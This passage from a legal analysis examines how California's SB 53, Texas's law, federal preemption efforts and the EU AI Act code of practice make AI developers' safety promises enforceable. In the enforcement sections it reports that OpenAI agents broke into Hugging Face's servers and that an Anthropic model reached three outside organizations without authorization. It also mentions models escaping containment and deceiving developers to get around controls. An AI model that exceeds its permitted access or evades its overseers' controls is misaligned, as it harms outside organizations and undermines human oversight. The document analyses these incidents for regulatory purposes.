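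If that reading is right, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it had complied anyway. Its system card describes software that monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, but only after the fact. OpenAI admitted that this monitoring would be inadequate for the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment risks would require.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes and expert judgment. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it, but US government testers saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

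OpenAI also handled uncertainty in two different ways. It labeled the model High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence, because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. A company is free to write a framework that works this way, but the April 2025 version does not clearly do so.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

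If the case had gone to court, the judge would have had to decide which side unclear wording should favor. US courts protect companies from penalties under rules they could not have understood, and one threw out an EPA fine against General Electric for that reason. But EPA had written those rules, whereas OpenAI wrote its own framework and could have fixed the wording before the release. In *Mandalia*, the UK Supreme Court refused to let the Border Agency choose a convenient reading of its own instruction, and a California judge might treat a company the same way. OpenAI's public claims of compliance would be easier to defend, because the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would apply to them.

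### Enforcement since February

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is not known to have brought a case over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. A week after Nolan's article, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was building an AI accountability program.

SB 53's first serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on August 10, a state emergency official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. An attack on another company's computers can fall outside all four of the act's kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the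 fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The duty to follow a framework has no such threshold, so OpenAI could have broken the law without having anything to report. Calvin and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said that Astra, which later became its first model to reach that level, was not involved in the attack.

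OpenAI could argue that breaking its older Preparedness Framework no longer violated SB 53, because it had named its Frontier Governance Framework as the one the law requires. The attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the older document fits that definition.

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety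 claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Bonta could have brought claims like these before SB 53 existed. California's consumer protection law already bans deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. Under both, a judge can order a company to change its conduct, which may matter more to the state than a $1 million penalty. SB 53 leaves these older remedies in place.

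### Whether the laws lead companies to promise less

A lawyer whose client can be penalized for breaking its own framework has an obvious reason to advise putting less in it. Johnston called the law's floor low because it lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed. Several companies have weakened their frameworks since 2025, but it is harder to tell whether the law had anything to do with it.

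Some of the changes came before SB 53 included a duty to publish and follow a framework, which the bill's author added in July 2025. In April 2025, when the bill was still about whistleblowers and public computing, OpenAI removed AI persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, planning to address it through rules for model behavior and limits on political uses (OpenAI). It also moved long-range autonomy from the risks it tracks most closely to a list of research topics, because it did not think it understood the danger well enough to set a threshold. That decision helped create the confusion over GPT-5.3-Codex.

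Anthropic's revision of February 24, 2026, is a better candidate because it came eight weeks after the law took effect. The company dropped its pledge to pause and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It gave three reasons: the science of testing was too uncertain to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest security standards by itself.

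None of these reasons is about legal liability, but that is weak evidence against a legal motive, since a company would be unlikely to advertise one. Stronger evidence against it is that Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, two months before the revision. Anthropic therefore already had grounds to argue that the law didn't cover the pause promise, and had less need to delete it. Competition explains the change at least as well. The revision also added commitments, including regular risk reports and outside review of some of them, which would be odd for a company that mainly wanted to avoid being caught in a breach.

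The law probably caused Anthropic and OpenAI to divide their promises between two documents. It may also have prompted OpenAI's plan to narrow the clause on misalignment safeguards, since the company announced the plan after it became possible for a breach of the clause to violate state law. But a company might clarify an embarrassing ambiguity even without the law.

Comparing companies cannot show whether SB 53 led developers to weaken their pause pledges, because the four that the Future of Life Institute found had done so are all large American companies that the law appears to cover. Comparing over time is little better, because competition was intensifying in the same months. The evidence so far is consistent with the law having a modest effect on what companies put in the legally required document, but it does not show that the law caused them to weaken their pledges.

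The ban on misleading statements limits how much a company gains by keeping two documents, because it covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in either document or elsewhere. If a company falsely claimed in its voluntary policy that it tests every model before internal use, the attorney general could sue over the claim without deciding which document was the framework. A promise about future conduct would be harder to challenge, for the same reasons as in BP's case.

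### Safe harbors for following NIST's framework

SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety framework it wrote for itself. A safe harbor instead gives a company legal protection for following a framework written by someone else, usually the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. That framework is voluntary guidance on how an organization should govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. It sets no capability thresholds and does not require companies to stop development.

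The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, also gives legal weight to voluntary frameworks. The act bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain things, such as discriminate unlawfully or encourage people to harm themselves. The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. A company has a defense if it discovers the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognized framework.

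A company that wants this defense may struggle to know what "substantially complies" means. NIST's profile lists more than 200 suggested actions, and organizations choose among them, so two companies could do very different things and both claim the defense.

Texas also refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change the Texas defense by revising a voluntary document, without a vote in Texas. Such a revision is a real possibility, since the Trump administration told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the parent framework.

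Colorado had planned to rely on NIST more heavily. Its 2024 law on AI discrimination would have required companies that used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to run a risk-management program, with NIST's framework as one of the benchmarks. A company that found and fixed a violation would have had a defense if it followed that framework or an equivalent one. Lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027 and does not require such a program. Texas is therefore the better current example of a NIST safe harbor for AI.

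The frontier laws also let developers follow certain federal standards for reporting incidents instead of the state's. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document and fails to do so violates California law. Nonbinding federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that opted into it.

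In California and New York, a federal standard can replace only the state's incident reporting rules, so a developer would still have to follow its framework. Illinois allows a federal standard to replace the whole act, but the standard must also match the state's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits. The White House's accord would not qualify, if only because it contains no rules for reporting incidents.

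### Federal attempts to preempt the state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Trump administration and some AI companies want a single national rule, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

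On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not itself cancel any state law, because the government has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a statute that would preempt state AI laws directly, as Cooley noted.

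By July 2026 the federal government had not challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court. Wilson Sonsini thought the Illinois law might be more vulnerable to a challenge because of its audits. Without a federal statute on frontier AI, the government would have to rely on broader arguments, such as that a state may not regulate commerce in the rest of the country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states.

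A free speech challenge to SB 53 might have a better chance. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because the requirement forced them to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could object that SB 53 similarly compels it to publish opinions about AI risk. California would answer that a safety framework describes a company's own precautions, which makes it closer to a product label than to a political statement. The duty to follow a framework regulates conduct, so it would be easier to defend than the duty to publish one.

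Developers have less to gain from federal preemption than they would if state laws conflicted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonized and calls them a de facto national standard, since the most capable models will operate in all three states. A company can write one framework for all three laws. The main extra burdens are New York's regulator and, from 2028, the Illinois audit.

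If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, companies could again break their frameworks without a specific penalty. Investors could still sue over false statements, and the Federal Trade Commission could still act against deception. State attorneys general might also still be able to enforce general consumer laws, depending on how broadly Congress wrote the statute. If Congress instead adopted California's approach nationwide, federal officials would enforce the frameworks, but companies would still decide what to put in them.

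## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

California requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves. The European Union put the duties in a statute, the AI Act, and asked independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice on how to meet them. A developer that ignores the code breaks no law, but it must convince the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it complies with the Act in some other way.

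### What the Act requires and what the code adds

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 of the Act requires their providers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

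The Act describes these duties only in general terms. Under Article 56, the AI Office, part of the Commission, must help developers and outside experts draw up more detailed codes. If the code had been inadequate, the Commission could have issued its own common rules, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers therefore had a good reason to help produce a workable code.

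The experts wrote three drafts before the Commission published the code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is relevant only to companies with duties under Article 55. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the official position that the code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

Specialists disagree about whether following the code gives a company a presumption of compliance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says it does, while *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, denies this. The Act's wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, supports the second view. Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but the Act grants a presumption only to those that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write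 at the Commission's request.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that a presumption of conformity shifts the burden of evidence but does not remove the duty. If a company followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to show that it had still broken the law. A company that follows the code has useful evidence in its favor, but the Commission can decide that this is not enough. *Boiling the Frog* noted in May 2026 that nobody had yet requested a harmonised standard for these duties.

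### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either.

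All these companies have the same duties if they offer the same kind of model in the EU. Under Article 55, a company that does not follow the code or a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta has to do it for everything.

### How much detail comes from the code

Incident reporting shows how much the code adds. Article 55 requires a provider to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. The safety chapter gives deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

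| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A signatory that reported a cyberattack on the ninth day would have broken its commitment, but it would have broken the law only if nine days was an undue delay. A judge looking for a benchmark would probably start with the code's five-day limit.

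These reporting duties cover some incidents that California's do not. A California official concluded that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Elsewhere, the safety chapter includes commitments the Act does not mention. Article 55 requires a provider to test its model. Signatories also commit to having qualified outsiders test it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for evaluators and finds none. Each signatory must write a safety framework and share it with the AI Office. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance.

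That last commitment resembles the pause pledges that several American developers have weakened. The company still chooses the criteria, as it does under California's SB 53. But the AI Office sees the criteria and can demand stronger safeguards under the Act if it thinks the criteria are too loose.

### The Commission's guidelines

In July 2025 the Commission also issued guidelines on which companies the rules cover and when. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they contain numbers that the Act lacks. For example, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

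The guidelines also make signing the code more attractive. The Commission plans to focus on whether signatories are following the code, and it may count their commitments in their favor when it sets a fine. It expects companies that don't sign to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

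This is a milder version of what OSHA did when it promised to inspect every employer that refused to join its program. The Commission has a reason to question developers that don't sign the code beyond wanting more signatures, but those developers still face more questions about the code than they would if they signed.

The guidelines matter more than their legal status suggests because the Act makes the Commission the only enforcer of these duties. When American bank regulators disagreed about leveraged lending, a bank could hope that its own regulator would be more lenient, but an AI developer in Europe has no other regulator to turn to. The Commission wrote the guidelines and declared the code adequate, and it also investigates and fines companies. A developer that thinks the guidelines are wrong may need to go to court to prove it, so most will probably find it cheaper to comply.

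### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards and order a company to withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing to answer a request or giving misleading answers can lead to a fine by itself. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million, far above California's maximum for a single violation. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

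*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with companies as the European Commission's "first tool of choice". But the Commission quickly moved to formal requests, sending the first on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It did not send the safety questions to every leading developer because it was already in close talks with some of them.

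Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, drawing on Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The European Commission confirmed the requests on November 25 in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they changed as a result. The Commission had not announced any fines by early December.

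Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from "the development" of their models, not just from their release. The Commission also says in its guidelines that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run.

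The argument from Article 55 is the stronger of the two, since the guidelines are only the Commission's own reading. The Commission would also have an easier case over a model that later went on sale in Europe than over one that was never released. The code cannot settle the question, because signatories' voluntary promise to manage risks during development cannot extend the Act's scope.

To fine a company, the European Commission must follow the procedure in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, on request, give the company access to its file. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before taking these steps, based on an initial finding that the company has broken the Act.

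A company can also offer commitments to resolve the Commission's concerns, and the Commission can make those commitments binding by formal decision. If the company breaks them, it faces a new case. This could turn a safety promise into an enforceable duty much more directly than the code does, but only for the company that made it.

Outsiders have a limited role. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A business that builds products on someone else's model has a stronger position than a member of the public. If its complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before closing them.

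### Four rulings on EU soft law

EU courts have not yet ruled on the AI code or the guidelines, but they have decided many cases about similar documents. Four of those cases cover most of the questions a developer would raise.

Salvatore Grimaldi was an Italian who had worked in Belgium and developed a condition affecting his hand. The Belgian fund for occupational diseases refused to compensate him because the condition was not on the national list. In the 1960s the Commission had recommended that governments compensate workers for a wider range of diseases. In *Grimaldi* (1989), the Court of Justice held that these recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national courts had to take them into consideration, especially when they helped to interpret national law or supplemented binding EU rules.

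*Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) concerned a cartel of companies that made insulated pipes for district heating. The Commission calculated their fines using guidelines it published after much of the conduct had taken place. The Court held that the Commission had limited its own discretion by publishing the guidelines. It could not depart from them in a particular case without reasons compatible with equal treatment, and a departure might also violate the principle of legitimate expectations, which English law also recognizes. The companies still lost because they should have foreseen that the Commission might raise its fines.

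In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), Belgium tried to annul a Commission recommendation on protecting people who gamble online, arguing that the Commission had no power to issue one on that subject. The Court refused to consider the challenge because a genuine recommendation has no binding effects to annul. A document that is a recommendation in name only can still be challenged, so the Court examined the wording, content and context of this one to confirm that it was genuine. Judge Randolph might have looked more closely at whether governments felt free to ignore it.

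The French banking federation got a ruling another way in *FBF v ACPR* (2021). The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and oversee retail products, and the French regulator, the ACPR, announced that it would apply them. The federation challenged that announcement in a French court, which asked the Court of Justice about the guidelines. That court held that banks could not ask it directly to annul the guidelines because they were not binding, even though banks were supposed to make every effort to comply. But it reviewed the guidelines' validity for the French court and upheld them.

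### A signatory fined despite following the code

Suppose a developer learns on Monday that its model has attacked a retailer's computers. It reports the attack on Friday, within the code's five-day deadline. The Commission decides that the developer had all the important facts by Monday evening and fines it for undue delay.

The developer's duty comes from the Act, so following the code does not make the developer immune. To fine a developer, the Commission must show that it broke the Act intentionally or negligently. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the fine. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

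We can only infer whether the fine would survive. The developer would rely mainly on *Dansk Rørindustri*, and the Commission would reply that independent experts wrote the code, so it is not a rule the Commission made for itself. That reply seems weak because the Commission declared the code adequate and stated in its own guidelines that it planned to judge signatories by whether they followed it. A court would probably expect the Commission to explain why it treated this developer worse than other signatories that reported in four days.

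An argument based on legitimate expectations would be riskier. EU courts normally require a precise and unconditional assurance, and approving a whole code as adequate is not a promise that a report on the fifth day is always soon enough.

The developer could also argue that it was not negligent to meet a deadline endorsed by the Commission, its only regulator. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that freight companies could not avoid a fine for running a cartel just because a law firm and an Austrian court had told them it was lawful. But the Austrian court could not speak for the Commission, which itself endorsed the deadline here. The developer would have a good chance of overturning or at least reducing the fine, although no EU court has decided such a case.

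The result would be different if the developer had signed the code but not followed it. The Act lets a company rely on a code as evidence of its own conduct, and a signature alone is very weak evidence of that.

### A non-signatory judged by the code

Suppose a developer that never signed the code tests its models only with its own staff. The Commission finds this inadequate, notes that the code calls for outside evaluators, and fines the company.

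A company does not break the law just by departing from the code, because Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only for breaking the Act or disobeying the Commission's formal demands. But a company that refuses to sign must still demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, and the Commission can judge whether its methods are adequate.

It is less clear how far the Commission can use the code as a yardstick. Article 55 requires testing that reflects "the state of the art". If most leading developers use outside evaluators, the Commission can reasonably cite the practice as evidence of what good testing looks like, much as an American jury can consider industry custom. A company that doesn't use them could reply that its own team is larger and better informed than any outside evaluator.

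A court would probably uphold the fine if the Commission answered that argument and explained which risks the company's tests had missed. If it had only listed the code's measures and marked which ones the company had not followed, a court would have good reason to annul the decision, because the Commission would have turned a voluntary code into a mandatory one without the procedure for making binding rules. The Ontario court objected to something similar in *Ainsley*.

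Some of the Commission's early practice suggests that it treats the code as a checklist. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, infers from the August requests that the AI Office expects companies to sign the code or comply with "its three chapters another way". If companies must match all three chapters, rather than only comply with the Act, they can choose their methods but not their goals, and Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act becomes much harder to dismiss.

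The company would find it hard to raise that complaint until the Commission acted against it. After *Belgium v Commission*, a direct challenge to the code or the guidelines would almost certainly fail. The French banks avoided that obstacle because a national regulator had adopted the guidelines they were challenging. No national regulator enforces these parts of the AI Act, so a company is much less likely to find a national decision to challenge.

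A private dispute might sometimes allow the Court of Justice to review the Commission's guidelines. If a hospital sued an AI company in a German court over a badly tested model, the judge might have to interpret Article 55 and could ask the Court whether the guidelines were valid. *Grimaldi* suggests that the judge should at least consider the guidelines, but that case was about formal recommendations, and applying it to a code written by outside experts would extend it further still.

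More realistically, the company would have to wait for a binding decision addressed to it, such as a fine or a formal order from the Commission to open its model for evaluation. It could probably challenge such an order in the General Court, but the case would mainly be about whether the Commission could inspect the model, and the judges might never need to decide how much weight the code deserves.
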